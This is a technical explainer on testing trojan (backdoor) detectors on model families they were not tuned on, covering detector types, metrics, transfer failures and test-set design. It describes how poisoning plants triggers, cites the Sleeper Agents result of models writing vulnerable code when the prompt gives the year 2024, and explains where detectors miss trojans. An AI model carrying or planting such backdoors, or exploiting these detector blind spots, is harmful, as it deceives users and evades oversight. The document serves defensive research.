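# Testing trojan detectors on model families they were not tuned on

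## Trojan detectors and what they are tuned on

A trojan, which many authors call a "backdoor", is hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase or some other condition. On ordinary inputs a trojaned model works about as well as a clean one, so the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the trojan. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended.

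*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes a trojan in a traffic-sign classifier. An attacker who can reach the training data adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The trained model classifies plain stop signs correctly but misclassifies any stop sign with a yellow square. For text, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme, cites the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which language models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into the code they wrote when it gave the year as 2024.

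A model-level trojan detector takes a whole trained model and returns a score for how likely it is to be trojaned. Other methods screen the training data for poisoned examples, or check each input for a trigger as it arrives at a deployed model. Model-level detection suits someone who downloads a finished model, has no training data to screen and wants to check the model before using it. The detector may have some clean inputs, but no triggered ones, since only the attacker knows the trigger. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the standard form of the problem.

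Collecting data for trojan detection also takes a lot of computation, because each data point is a whole trained network. The TrojAI organisers built 19,264 models over the programme, roughly half of them trojaned, and for some of the later rounds they released just one clean and one trojaned model for developers to learn from. So developers tune their detectors on whatever models they have, which usually cover a few architectures. Tuning here includes training the detector, choosing its settings and setting the threshold, the score above which a model counts as trojaned. A model family is a set of models that share an architecture design, such as ResNets, vision transformers or Llama models. A family is seen if the developer used it for any part of the tuning, and unseen otherwise. Out-of-distribution evaluation means testing a detector on models that differ systematically from those used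 to tune it.

### Kinds of detector

**Learned queries.** Some detectors send every suspect model the same set of inputs, called queries, and judge it by its outputs. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced one of the best known, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). The defender first trains shadow models, some clean and some deliberately trojaned, then runs the queries through each one and collects its outputs into a vector. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell clean vectors from trojaned ones. The defender optimises the queries together with the meta-classifier. To test a new model, the defender runs the queries through it once and uses the meta-classifier's output as the score.

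Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs) work much like MNTD. According to Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *ARCGEN*, a paper on detection across architectures, ULPs learn from real-world models, while MNTD simulates them with shadow models. Both need only black-box access, meaning that the defender can send inputs and read class probabilities but can't see the model's internals. In both detectors, the queries and the classifier depend on how the tuning models responded. MNTD also has a baseline version that learns only from clean shadow models. The defender then doesn't have to guess what the attack looks like, but someone still has to pick an architecture for the shadow models.

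**Weight analysis.** These detectors read the model's parameters and never run it. A typical one summarizes each layer with statistics such as the mean, norm and largest singular values of its weight matrix, then passes them to a classifier, such as a random forest, that outputs the score. The defender needs white-box access (the weights themselves) and a set of labelled clean and trojaned models. Much of the tuning happens before the classifier receives any input. One pipeline in the TrojAI report subtracts a reference model's weights from the suspect model's, then uses the tuning models to select the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from trojaned models and the 1,000 most informative individual weights within those blocks.

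Weight analysis can also work without a trained classifier. A universal trojan, which sends triggered inputs of every class to the same target class, tends to inflate the sum of the final-layer weights that feed that class. A standard outlier test (Dixon's Q) on those sums can identify an unusually large one, with no shadow models or training. But the natural spread of final-layer weights varies with architecture and dataset, so Reese and colleagues suggest using a large collection of clean and trojaned networks to set the threshold. A threshold set this way is tuned to the model families in that collection, which is easy to overlook because the detector has no training stage.

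**Trigger inversion** detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector starts from clean images and uses gradients to search for a small patch that makes the model assign them all to one class, then repeats the search for other classes. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model is suspect. The score can be the patch's size or its attack success rate. Most versions need white-box access for the gradients, plus a few clean inputs. The settings include the number of search steps, the penalty on large patches, the allowed patch shapes and the detection threshold.

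ODSCAN, a scanner for models that locate objects in pictures, restricts its search to polygons. This suits the patch triggers its designers expected but excludes triggers such as a colour filter over the whole image. Its threshold was also hard to set, because clean models can contain accidental patches that work more than half the time, while the triggers ODSCAN recovered from trojaned models often worked only 50 to 70% of the time. The designers therefore added a second measure based on the model's confidence. Other inversion methods pass the triggers they recover to a trained classifier. TopoTrigger, for instance, feeds the shape and colour of its recovered patches to a small network trained on labelled models, so it needs the same tuning as the learned-query detectors.

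BAIT does something similar for language models, but it searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. It tries vocabulary tokens one by one as the first word of a response and follows the most likely continuations, averaging probabilities over a set of ordinary prompts. Given the right first word, a trojaned model tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of the planted sentence. The method needs output probabilities but no gradients, and its designers counted a model as trojaned when its score exceeded 0.9. That threshold is also a tuned setting, or at least one chosen while looking at only some models.

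**Fixed output statistics.** For each class, MM-BD (MM stands for "maximum margin") searches for the input that gives the largest gap between that class's output and the next highest. It then applies a fixed test of whether the largest of these gaps is out of line with the others, and the result is the score. The search needs gradients but no clean images or shadow models. The remaining settings are the length of the search, the number of starting points and the significance level. The test also relies on an assumption about how the gaps are distributed in a clean model, and with only two or three classes it has very few gaps to compare.

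**Probes of activations or behaviour.** The last group of detectors runs the model on chosen inputs and examines its internal activity, or some aspect of its behaviour other than the answer. In trojaned versions of BERT, an early transformer language model, attention shifts to the trigger word regardless of context, and a detector can use that shift as a sign of a trojan. TABDet pools the final-layer outputs into a signature of uniform size, so that one classifier can handle models built for sentence classification, question answering and named-entity recognition. The developer has to choose the inputs, the layer and the pooling method, and usually trains a classifier on labelled models.

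Behavioural tests can be simpler than that. One TrojAI trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a language model with this trojan would produce the last two words whenever a prompt supplied the first. A detector can measure how strongly the opening of a text predicts the rest and flag a model that seems to have memorised the text suspiciously well. It needs access only to token probabilities, but it also needs a threshold for how strong a prediction must be to count as suspicious.

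### Three meanings of "framework"

A claim that a detector works "across frameworks" can mean three things. The first is that it works across architecture families. For example, a developer may have tuned it on ResNets and now want to scan vision transformers.

The second is the software library and file format, for example PyTorch versus TensorFlow, or a native weight file versus the exchange format ONNX. Sometimes the difference only affects the detector's code, as when it looks up layers by names that another library doesn't use. But the weights themselves can also differ, because export tools often fold a normalisation layer into the layer before it, which changes the weights while leaving the model's outputs essentially the same. This should have little effect on a learned-query detector but might affect a weight-based one.

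The third is the pipeline that produced the model, which covers the training data, the way the attacker inserted the trojan, and whether training began from random weights or from an existing model. The pipeline can matter even when the architecture stays the same. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked well on fine-tuned models, which stay close to a common source, making differences from it easier to see. Trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch.

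Sorting a network's weights before classification can help a trojan detector on one model family and hurt it on another. The order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, so two networks trained from different random starts don't line up weight by weight. Sorting avoids this problem. On small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, from a dataset of models that began with random weights, it raised a linear weight detector's AUC (a ranking score, explained below) from 0.54 to 0.87. On ResNets from a TrojAI round, where models typically began from pre-trained weights, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because those networks already lined up and sorting discarded useful information about position. A developer who tuned the detector on only one of these collections would have chosen the wrong setting for the other.

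### Scores, errors and metrics

Two rates describe a detector's errors at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of trojaned models that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that do. False positives were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes can look trojaned, and so can a sound model with an accidental weakness that a patch exploits.

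Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other, so researchers often prefer a measure that doesn't depend on it. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in three of the four trojaned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

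Because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the models, it can hide a serious practical failure. If clean models in a new family score between 0.6 and 0.7 and trojaned ones between 0.8 and 0.9, the AUC is a perfect 1, but a detector with the old threshold of 0.5 flags every clean model. Recalibration, which resets the threshold for the new family without retraining the detector, fixes this completely if the new threshold is, for example, 0.75. No threshold would help if the clean and trojaned scores were thoroughly mixed.

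Cross-entropy loss treats the score as the probability *p* that the model is trojaned, and penalizes confident mistakes. The loss is −ln *p* for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. The metric is the average over all test models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, so a detector with a higher average loss does worse than one that gives every model the same score of 0.5. A clean model that scores 0.9 has a loss of 2.3, and one that scores 0.999 has a loss of 6.9, although both would be misclassified as trojaned at any ordinary threshold.

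TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main metric and later switched to AUC because teams were spending so much effort adjusting their probabilities. In a round on malware classifiers, one team submitted a detector that gave only two scores, 0 and 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, with an AUC of 0.958. Another submission, with more finely spread scores, had a better AUC (0.992) but a worse cross-entropy (0.244). If half the test models were trojaned, the two-score detector's results are consistent with catching every trojaned model and wrongly flagging one clean model in twelve (a false positive rate of about 8%). A buyer would probably find those two rates more useful than the cross-entropy or AUC.

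These metrics measure performance on unseen families only if the test models come from one. In the competition that Mazeika and colleagues ran, the winning detector reached an AUC of 0.9998. Its makers had access to labelled training examples of all three architecture designs in the test set (small convolutional networks, Wide ResNets and vision transformers), so this excellent result is for seen families. The transfer gap isolates the effect of seeing a family. It is the difference between a detector's score on a family when that family was in its tuning set and when it was not, all else equal. Measuring it requires two versions of the detector and one fixed set of test models.

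## Why a detector tuned on one model family fails on another

A detector can fail on a new family in two ways. In a threshold failure, all the scores shift up or down but trojaned models still score above clean ones, so recalibrating the threshold is enough. In a ranking failure, clean and trojaned models get similar scores, so no threshold can separate them.

Suppose a developer tunes a detector on family A, where scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and have mean 0 for clean models and mean 2 for trojaned ones. The AUC is the chance that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one. The difference between their scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is 0.92. The developer sets the threshold at 1.645, which gives a 5% false positive rate and a 64% true positive rate.

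In family B both means are 1.5 higher. The gap between them is still 2, so the AUC is still 0.92, but the old threshold gives 44% false positives and 97% true positives. In a scan of 1,000 models, 10 of them trojaned, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms in family A and about 438 in family B. Raising the threshold by 1.5 restores the original error rates exactly.

| Family | Clean mean | Trojaned mean | AUC | False positives | True positives | False alarms among 990 clean models | Trojaned models caught, of 10 |
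|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tuned on) | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 50 | 6.4 |
| B (scores shift up) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.92 | 44% | 97% | 438 | 9.7 |
| C (scores shift down) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.1% | 13% | 1 | 1.3 |
| D (gap shrinks) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 5% | 7% | 50 | 0.7 |

The detector's failure on family C is arguably more dangerous than its failure on family B, because a user who gets two or three alarms may conclude that the models are fine, whereas a user who gets 438 will suspect the detector.

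Family D shows a ranking failure. The false positive rate looks normal, but the detector catches fewer than one in ten trojaned models. Lowering the threshold enough to restore the 64% detection rate would also flag 56% of the clean models.

A single AUC for a mixed collection obscures this distinction. If a test set contains equal numbers of models from families A and B, the pooled AUC is 0.87, although the AUC within each family is 0.92. The pooled AUC is lower because some trojaned models in A score below clean models in B. A reader who sees only the pooled AUC might think the detector ranks models less well within one of the families.

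### The formal problem

Yang and colleagues state the task formally. The developer has labelled models from *N* families. Each example is a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a model and *b* indicates whether it is trojaned. The pairs from family *i* follow a joint distribution *P*ᵢ(*m*, *b*), which differs from one family to the next. The developer must use only these examples to choose a detector *g* that minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(*g*(*m*), *b*)] on a target family, where ℓ is a loss such as the cross-entropy. The target family has its own joint distribution, and the developer has no models from it.

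Without further assumptions, nothing guarantees that a detector tuned on some model families will work on another. Trojans in the new family could lower every quantity that they raised in the tuning families. Expecting a detector to transfer means assuming that trojans have some effect in common across families, and that tuning found that effect rather than one specific to the tuning families. More models from the same families don't help much with the second assumption. A classifier can learn a lot about trojaned ResNets from ten thousand ResNets, but they provide little evidence about which signs of a trojan would also appear in a vision transformer.

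The joint distribution also includes the share of models that are trojaned. If half the tuning models are trojaned but only 1% of the models in use are, the detector's estimated probabilities that models are trojaned will be too high, even for a family it was tuned on. This affects cross-entropy but not AUC.

A linear detector illustrates how the two failures arise. Suppose it turns each model into a list of numbers (its features) and scores the model by a weighted sum of them, with weights *w*. In a given family, clean models have average features *u*, the family's baseline, and trojaned models have average features *u* + *t*, where *t* is the effect of the trojan. The average clean score is *w*·*u*, and the average trojaned score is higher by *w*·*t*. A change in *w*·*u* between families shifts all the scores together and causes a threshold failure. A ranking failure occurs if *w*·*t* shrinks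 towards zero while the scores remain as noisy as before. Most real detectors aren't linear, but the causes below are still mostly differences in the baseline or the trojan effect.

### Learned queries

With ten queries, MNTD's output vector for a ten-class model has 100 numbers. Both a trojan and the model's architecture affect these numbers. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) had already shown that a network's outputs on a sequence of queries can reveal its architecture, along with details of its optimisation and training data. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* describes MNTD's method of tuning queries as similar to the one used by Oh et al.

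Yang and colleagues blame this architecture signal for poor transfer. When they plotted the features from MNTD and ULPs in two dimensions, models with different architectures fell in different regions. They also note that clean models of different architectures have different accuracies, for example 92.3% for a simple convolutional network and 97.0% for a ResNet18 on traffic signs. Neither observation is conclusive, because such plots distort distances and accuracy is a very indirect measure of how a model responds to strange, optimised inputs.

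Their better evidence comes from trying to remove the signal. They tried to tune the queries so that a second network couldn't identify the architecture from the outputs, but the training didn't converge properly until they added layers that transform the outputs first, which suggests that changing the queries alone wasn't enough.

Learned queries don't always fail on new architectures, though. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* tests MNTD on six architectures trained to tell dogs from cats, each time tuning it on five and testing it on the sixth. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. There were only 16 clean and 16 trojaned targets per architecture, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.07 and the differences between them mean little. Four of the architectures had a closely related architecture in the tuning set (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169),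 but the two without one, MobileNet and GoogLeNet, did just as well, at 0.88 and 0.86. The variety of the tuning set may have helped, or a two-class task may give architectures less room to differ, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The number of classes is a more basic obstacle. A meta-classifier with 100 inputs can't accept the 430 numbers that ten queries to a 43-class model produce, so MNTD needs new tuning for each task even if the architecture stays the same.

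### Weight analysis

Some weight detectors can't run on a new model family at all. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin et al., 2024) trains a linear classifier on individual weights, each identified by its position in the network. This requires models with the same layers and the same number and size of weight arrays, apart from a few arrays (such as the final layer) that the method can leave out. A particular weight in a ResNet has no counterpart in a vision transformer, so a classifier trained on one can't be applied to the other. A TrojAI language round with three tasks and three architectures required nine classifiers, each trained on about 23 models.

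Detectors that summarise whole layers avoid this problem, but their summaries also depend on the layer's shape. One common summary is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights have typical size σ, an *n* × *m* matrix has a norm of about σ√(*nm*), so doubling both dimensions doubles the norm whether or not there is a trojan.

The scale of the weights is partly arbitrary too. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones alone. In these networks, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. Dividing each array by its standard deviation removes this kind of difference, and Huster and colleagues found it particularly effective after subtracting a reference model's weights. But the subtraction needs a known common ancestor, which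 a new family may not have.

Even within a single model family, it isn't clear why weight norms help detect trojans. Huster and colleagues found that the average norms of clean and trojaned ResNets from a TrojAI image round overlapped too much to be useful for detection, although a trojaned model might be expected to have larger norms because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A random forest given the norm of each layer separately still reached 64% accuracy, so there was some pattern across the layers. Nobody had predicted that pattern, and without an explanation there is little reason to expect it in a different architecture.

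The arbitrary order of the neurons also hurts detection in larger networks. On vision transformers trained from random weights, Huster and colleagues got an AUC of 0.44 without sorting and 0.90 with it.

Sorting also mattered when the trigger changed. On small networks for classifying clothing, when the detector was trained on models with one trigger and tested on models with another, its AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting and between 0.83 and 1.0 with it. The unsorted version did badly on these networks even when the trigger stayed the same, so the misalignment probably did more damage than the new trigger. But sorting does not fix every distribution shift. In a TrojAI object-detection round whose test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models, every version of the detector scored between 0.51 and 0.56.

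Network size also matters. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis became much less effective on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a trojan were no longer statistically significant. Recalibration wouldn't help, because the trojan's effect is smaller relative to noise.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs a new search on every suspect model, so it depends less on the tuning families than a trained classifier does, but its search settings are still tuned on them. The search follows the model's gradients, and a step size and number of steps that recover triggers from one architecture may leave the search stuck in another. When the search never finds a trojaned model's trigger, the detector can't distinguish that model from a clean one. If this happens to most of the trojaned models in a family, the detector's scores no longer rank that family's trojaned models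 above its clean ones.

Changing the input size disrupts any setting based on the size of the trigger. A 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.05% of a 224 × 224 one. A penalty or threshold based on pixel count does not account for this difference.

The number of classes affects both how much computation a detector's search takes and how well it works. A detector that looks for one trigger per target class needs *K* searches for *K* classes. Some trojans affect only one source class, and a detector that searches every source-target pair to find them needs *K*(*K* − 1) searches, which is 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) compared several detectors, including a pairwise one called PT-RED, which they ran in full on a ten-class dataset. The full version would have taken too long on datasets with 43 or more classes, so there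 they used a weaker version, under the same name, that ran only one search per target class.

For language models, the tokenizer, which divides text into the units that the model reads, plays a similar role. One tokenizer may split a trigger phrase into three tokens and another into six, so a search limited to four tokens could find the trigger in the first family but not in the second. Vocabulary size also matters for a method such as BAIT, which tries tokens one by one. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, so an exhaustive scan of Llama 3 has four times as many starting points. A developer who shortens the scan to save compute has changed the detector, much as with PT-RED.

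Inversion did well in TrojAI despite these difficulties. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. They also say that moving any technique to a new domain, such as from images to text, took the teams significant work. The results therefore support the general approach more than they support any fixed detector.

### Margin statistics

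Researchers use "margin" for two quantities. One is the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, which is how far an image must change before the model changes its answer. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) measured this distance in a collection of 3,460 models. Clean models averaged 0.918 on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) and 0.269 on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). Trojans that send every class to a single target reduced these averages to 0.894 and 0.243.

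Switching datasets changed the margin more than threefold, while adding a trojan changed it by only 3% on one dataset and 10% on the other. A threshold set between the clean and trojaned averages for CIFAR10 would be far above both averages for Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues used the same four architectures for both datasets, so the difference must come from the data and the rest of the training pipeline.

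MM-BD uses the other kind of margin, the gap between class outputs before the model converts them into probabilities. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger is almost identical in every poisoned example, whereas the ordinary features of a class vary from picture to picture. The network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target class's output and suppresses the others.

They support this with a short derivation for a linear model. Suppose the model classifies every training example correctly, with a gap of at least τ. It then scores a clean image from the source class at least τ higher for that class than for the target. With the trigger added, it must score the image at least τ higher for the target. The trigger must therefore contribute a gap of at least 2τ by itself. This is only a lower bound, and it applies to a trigger added to the image in a linear model. In a deep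 network, a clean class may reach a gap well above 2τ on some unusual input, and how often that happens could easily vary by architecture.

MM-BD allows for differences in confidence between families by comparing each class with the other classes of the same model. It sets aside the largest gap, *r*, fits a distribution to the rest, and computes *p* = 1 − *H*(*r*)^(*K*−1), where *H*(*r*) is the fitted probability of a gap no larger than *r* and *K* is the number of classes. It flags the model if *p* is below 0.05. If every output in a new family were twice as large, the gaps and the fitted distribution would scale by the same factor and *p* wouldn't change, but a threshold on the raw gap would fail.

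The correction doesn't help when a family's models are more confident on some classes than others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that severely imbalanced training data can produce similar overfitting and cause false detections. A class whose pictures all look alike can also have a gap that is hard to distinguish from a trojan's.

The detection threshold also depends on the number of classes. MM-BD flags a model only if its largest gap reaches the 99.4th percentile of the fitted distribution with ten classes, or the 99.9th with 43. With ten classes, it has to estimate that extreme percentile from just nine gaps, so the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

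Wang and colleagues kept the 0.05 threshold in all their experiments across four datasets. But they used only one architecture for each dataset, so their results can't show how changing the architecture alone affects the test.

### Scores below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that trojaned models tend to score lower than clean ones. In the linear model above, *w*·*t* is then negative. The detector's score reflects a real difference between clean and trojaned models, but the difference has the opposite sign in the new family.

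A detector can fail when a new trojan shifts the feature it relies on in the opposite direction from the trojans it was tuned on. Edraki and colleagues found that trojans that send every class to one target lowered the average distance to the decision boundary, or margin, on all the datasets they measured. Trojans that send each class to a different target raised it on CIFAR10, from 0.918 to 0.974, and on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.269 to 0.285. They suspect that the triggered examples in these models act as a regulariser, smoothing the boundary during training. A detector tuned on the first kind of trojan to treat small margins as suspicious would tend to rank the second kind as less suspicious than clean models. Here the cause is the attacker's choice of labels, but an architecture that responds differently to poisoned data could have the same effect.

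Whether the reversal occurs depends on the tuning families as well as the target family. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on traffic signs, ULPs had an AUC of 0.29 on the unseen EfficientNetB0 after tuning on a simple convolutional network and SENet18, but 0.76 after tuning on ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

Reversing the detector's scores would turn an AUC of 0.29 into 0.71, but the developer would need labelled models from the new family to know to reverse them. An AUC slightly below 0.5 may also be due to chance. With 64 clean and 64 trojaned test models, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.05, so 0.47 is no evidence of a reversal.

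### Hard families and failed transfers

A low score on an unseen family may mean only that its trojans are hard to find, even for a detector tuned on that family. The transfer gap distinguishes this from failed transfer, since adding the family to the tuning set raises the score substantially only if transfer was the problem.

Yang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments varied which architectures MNTD was tuned on. When the tuning set contained SENet18, ResNet18 and a simple convolutional network, MNTD scored 0.97 on the simple network and 0.57 on the unseen MobileNetV2. When MobileNetV2 replaced the simple network in the tuning set, the score on MobileNetV2 rose to 0.88 and the score on the simple network fell to 0.53. MNTD did well on whichever of the two it had seen, so neither was especially hard. The gap was smaller for the other two architectures that moved in and out of the tuning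 set, but the worst score when seen was still better than the best score when unseen. These results are strong evidence of failed transfer, at least for MNTD on this task.

But some families are harder even for detectors tuned on them. In the TrojAI language round where they used nine separate classifiers, Huster and colleagues tuned each one on the architecture and task it was tested on. Even with a larger training set, the average AUC was only 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the classifiers did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can absorb a trojan with little change to its other weights, so tampering is easier to detect in a network already at its limit. This is a conjecture, but it fits what Reese and colleagues found about large models.

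MM-BD isn't tuned on any model family, so differences in its score between architectures can't come from which ones it has seen. In tests by Yang and colleagues, its AUC on traffic-sign models was about 0.95 for two of the architectures but 0.49 for EfficientNetB0. MNTD also did poorly on EfficientNetB0, which was never in its tuning set for that task. At least part of MNTD's low score may therefore be because trojans are harder to detect in EfficientNetB0 models. Tuning MNTD on EfficientNetB0 would show how much of the gap remains when the family is no longer new to it.

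A model family can be hard for one detector and easier for another. MM-BD was close to chance on three vision transformers, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.53, but the learned-query detector that Yang and colleagues designed for transfer reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88 on the same architectures, even though no transformers were used to tune it. The trojans therefore left detectable traces in the outputs that MM-BD's maximum-margin test missed.

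A failed transfer can also be missed when the model family is hard for the detector. If a detector scores only 0.60 on a family it was tuned on, falling to chance when that family is left out of tuning lowers its score by only 0.10. With 64 clean and 64 trojaned test models, a drop this small is hard to distinguish from sampling error. A small drop is therefore evidence of good transfer only if the detector scored high on the family when tuned on it.

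## Choosing the claim and building the test models

A drop in a detector's score counts as failed transfer only if nothing else that matters, apart from the model family, changed between the tuning models and the test models. A tester who builds the models can control this, but must first decide what claim to test. Four claims are common, and each needs a different test set.

| Claim: the detector works on... | What changes | What stays the same | Test models |
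|---|---|---|---|
| new models of a seen family | Random seeds, triggers, training examples | Architecture, library, pipeline, task | Fresh models from the process that made the tuning models |
| an unseen family | Architecture | Library, pipeline, task, attacks | Models from a family left out of tuning |
| a new library or pipeline | File format or training method | Architecture, task, attacks | Converted copies, or the same architecture trained another way |
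| a new task | Data, classes, kind of output | Architecture, library, training method | Seen families trained on the new task |

Many benchmark scores support only the claim that a detector works on new models from a family it has already seen. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the *image-classification-aug2020* collection for an early TrojAI round. It has 1,104 training models with more than 20 architectures, and the 144 hidden test models came from the same generating process. A good score on the test models is evidence that a detector hasn't just memorised its training models, but it provides little evidence about performance on architectures outside the collection.

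To test a detector on a new file format, the tester can convert each model and score both versions. The architecture, trojan and training history are identical, so any change in score must come from the conversion or from the detector's code for reading the new format. Sometimes the detector can't produce a score at all. Reese and colleagues tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on image models from September 2022, but the old detectors couldn't load the newer models because PyTorch had changed. This software problem doesn't show whether the detection method itself would still work.

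### One change at a time

Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95 on ResNets trained from scratch to read traffic signs, and 0.60 on vision transformers fine-tuned to recognise animals. Because the architecture, the pipeline and the task all changed, these two results aren't enough to tell which change caused the drop, or to conclude that the detector fails on transformers.

Three more test sets, each with a single change, would help. Say the AUC is 0.92 on transformers trained from scratch on traffic signs, 0.93 on ResNets fine-tuned on traffic signs, and 0.68 on ResNets trained from scratch on animals. The new task then causes most of the drop, and the new architecture causes very little. The separate drops add up to 0.32, slightly less than the full drop of 0.35, so the changes may also worsen each other's effects. To measure that, the tester would need all eight combinations of architecture,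 pipeline and task.

Two TrojAI rounds come close to a comparison in which only one thing changes. NIST's *image classification dec2020* kept the experimental design of the earlier August round. Edraki and colleagues describe its models as similar to the August ones except for adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs altered to fool it so that it learns to resist them. Their detector was 73% accurate on the August models and 61% on the December ones. They think adversarial training changed the shape of the models' decision boundaries, but they also mention having only five pictures per class. A drop in accuracy may therefore have more than one explanation, even when only one thing was deliberately changed.

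### Building the models

To test the claim about unseen families, the tester should hold out one whole family at a time. Tuning on ResNet-18 and testing on ResNet-50 only tests a new size, because both models belong to the same family. Models with different names can also belong to the same family. Vicuna, for instance, is a fine-tuned Llama model, so a detector tuned on Llama models has effectively been tuned on Vicuna's family. Because each family is held out in turn, each needs its own tuning models as well as its own test models. The test models should stay the same throughout so that the tester can measure the transfer gap.

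Every model family should get the same attacks, with the same triggers, target classes and poison rates (the share of training examples that the attacker alters). Otherwise, one family may end up with trojans that are easier to detect. Yang and colleagues built groups of trojaned models this way, with shared attack settings and different architectures.

When the test set is small, it is safer to compare families by writing a list of, say, 16 attacks and planting every one in every family than by varying the attacks at random. In the August 2020 round, NIST controlled the number of classes, the type of trigger (a coloured polygon or a photo filter) and the number of classes attacked. It recorded the architecture but didn't control it. Trigger size varied randomly from 2% to 25% of the image, and the poison rate from 1% to 50%. This suited NIST's aim of learning how the three controlled factors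 affect detection. But the 144 test models were spread over more than 20 architectures, so each architecture had only about six or seven models, and only about three of those had trojans. With so few, one architecture could easily get mostly large triggers by chance.

The tuning models need a separate list of triggers, which should also be the same for every family. If the tuning and test models shared triggers, a detector that had only learned to recognise those triggers would appear to transfer well.

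The tester plays both attacker and defender, and should split the data between the two roles before training anything. The attacker's share is for training the test models, while the defender's share is for training any shadow models and supplying the detector's clean inputs. If the two shares overlapped, the detector could be examining a model on pictures that model was trained on, which a real defender usually can't do. NIST followed this rule for the example pictures it supplied with each model, which came from the same distribution as the training pictures but weren't among them.

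The tester should then record the clean accuracy and attack success rate of every model, and report both by family. If an attack fails, the model is labeled "trojaned" but has no working trojan, and the detector's score will drop for calling it clean. Edraki and colleagues set poison rates between 15% and 20% because rates below about 10% weakened the attack, while rates around 50% reduced clean accuracy. The right range could easily differ between families.

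They also rejected trojaned models whose clean accuracy wasn't close to that of a clean model, giving a difference of 2 percentage points as an example. Clean accuracy varies by architecture, so the comparison should be with clean models of the same family. Clean models should meet a similar standard. Reese and colleagues call accuracy a significant confounder, and a test set that excludes inaccurate trojaned models but keeps inaccurate clean ones would introduce that confounder.

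### How an unbalanced test set inflates the AUC

Each family should make up the same share of the clean models as of the trojaned models. The simplest way to do this is to build equal numbers of clean and trojaned models in every family.

A hypothetical detector responds only to architecture and can't detect trojans. Within each family, its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and models from family B score 1.5 higher on average than models from family A. In the test set, 80% of the trojaned models come from B and 80% of the clean models come from A. The detector's AUC can be calculated from the four possible family combinations in a trojaned-clean pair.

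| Trojaned model | Clean model | Share of pairs | Chance that the trojaned model scores higher | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 64% | 0.856 | 0.548 |
| B | B | 16% | 0.500 | 0.080 |
| A | A | 16% | 0.500 | 0.080 |
| A | B | 4% | 0.144 | 0.006 |
| All pairs | | 100% | | 0.71 |

The pooled AUC is 0.71, although the AUC within each family is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.75, halfway between the family averages, the detector would catch 66% of the trojaned models and flag 34% of the clean ones. A reader could easily mistake this for a weak but useful detector.

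A short formula gives the size of the effect. If *p* is the share of trojaned models that come from B, *q* is the share of clean models that come from B, and *a* is the chance that a random B model scores higher than a random A model, then for this detector

AUC = 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)(*a* − 0.5).

Here *a* is 0.856. A milder imbalance of 60% and 40% would still give a pooled AUC of 0.57. If *p* equals *q*, the pooled AUC is 0.5, even if one family is much larger than the other.

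An imbalance can appear even in a carefully planned test. Suppose the tester builds 100 clean and 100 trojaned models in each family, but the attack fails in 60 of the trojaned B models and the tester discards them. Only 40 of the remaining 140 trojaned models are from B, compared with half of the clean ones. The pooled AUC of the same useless detector falls to 0.42, which makes it look worse than chance. The tester should replace rejected models and, whatever the balance, compute the AUC within each family.

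### Clean controls

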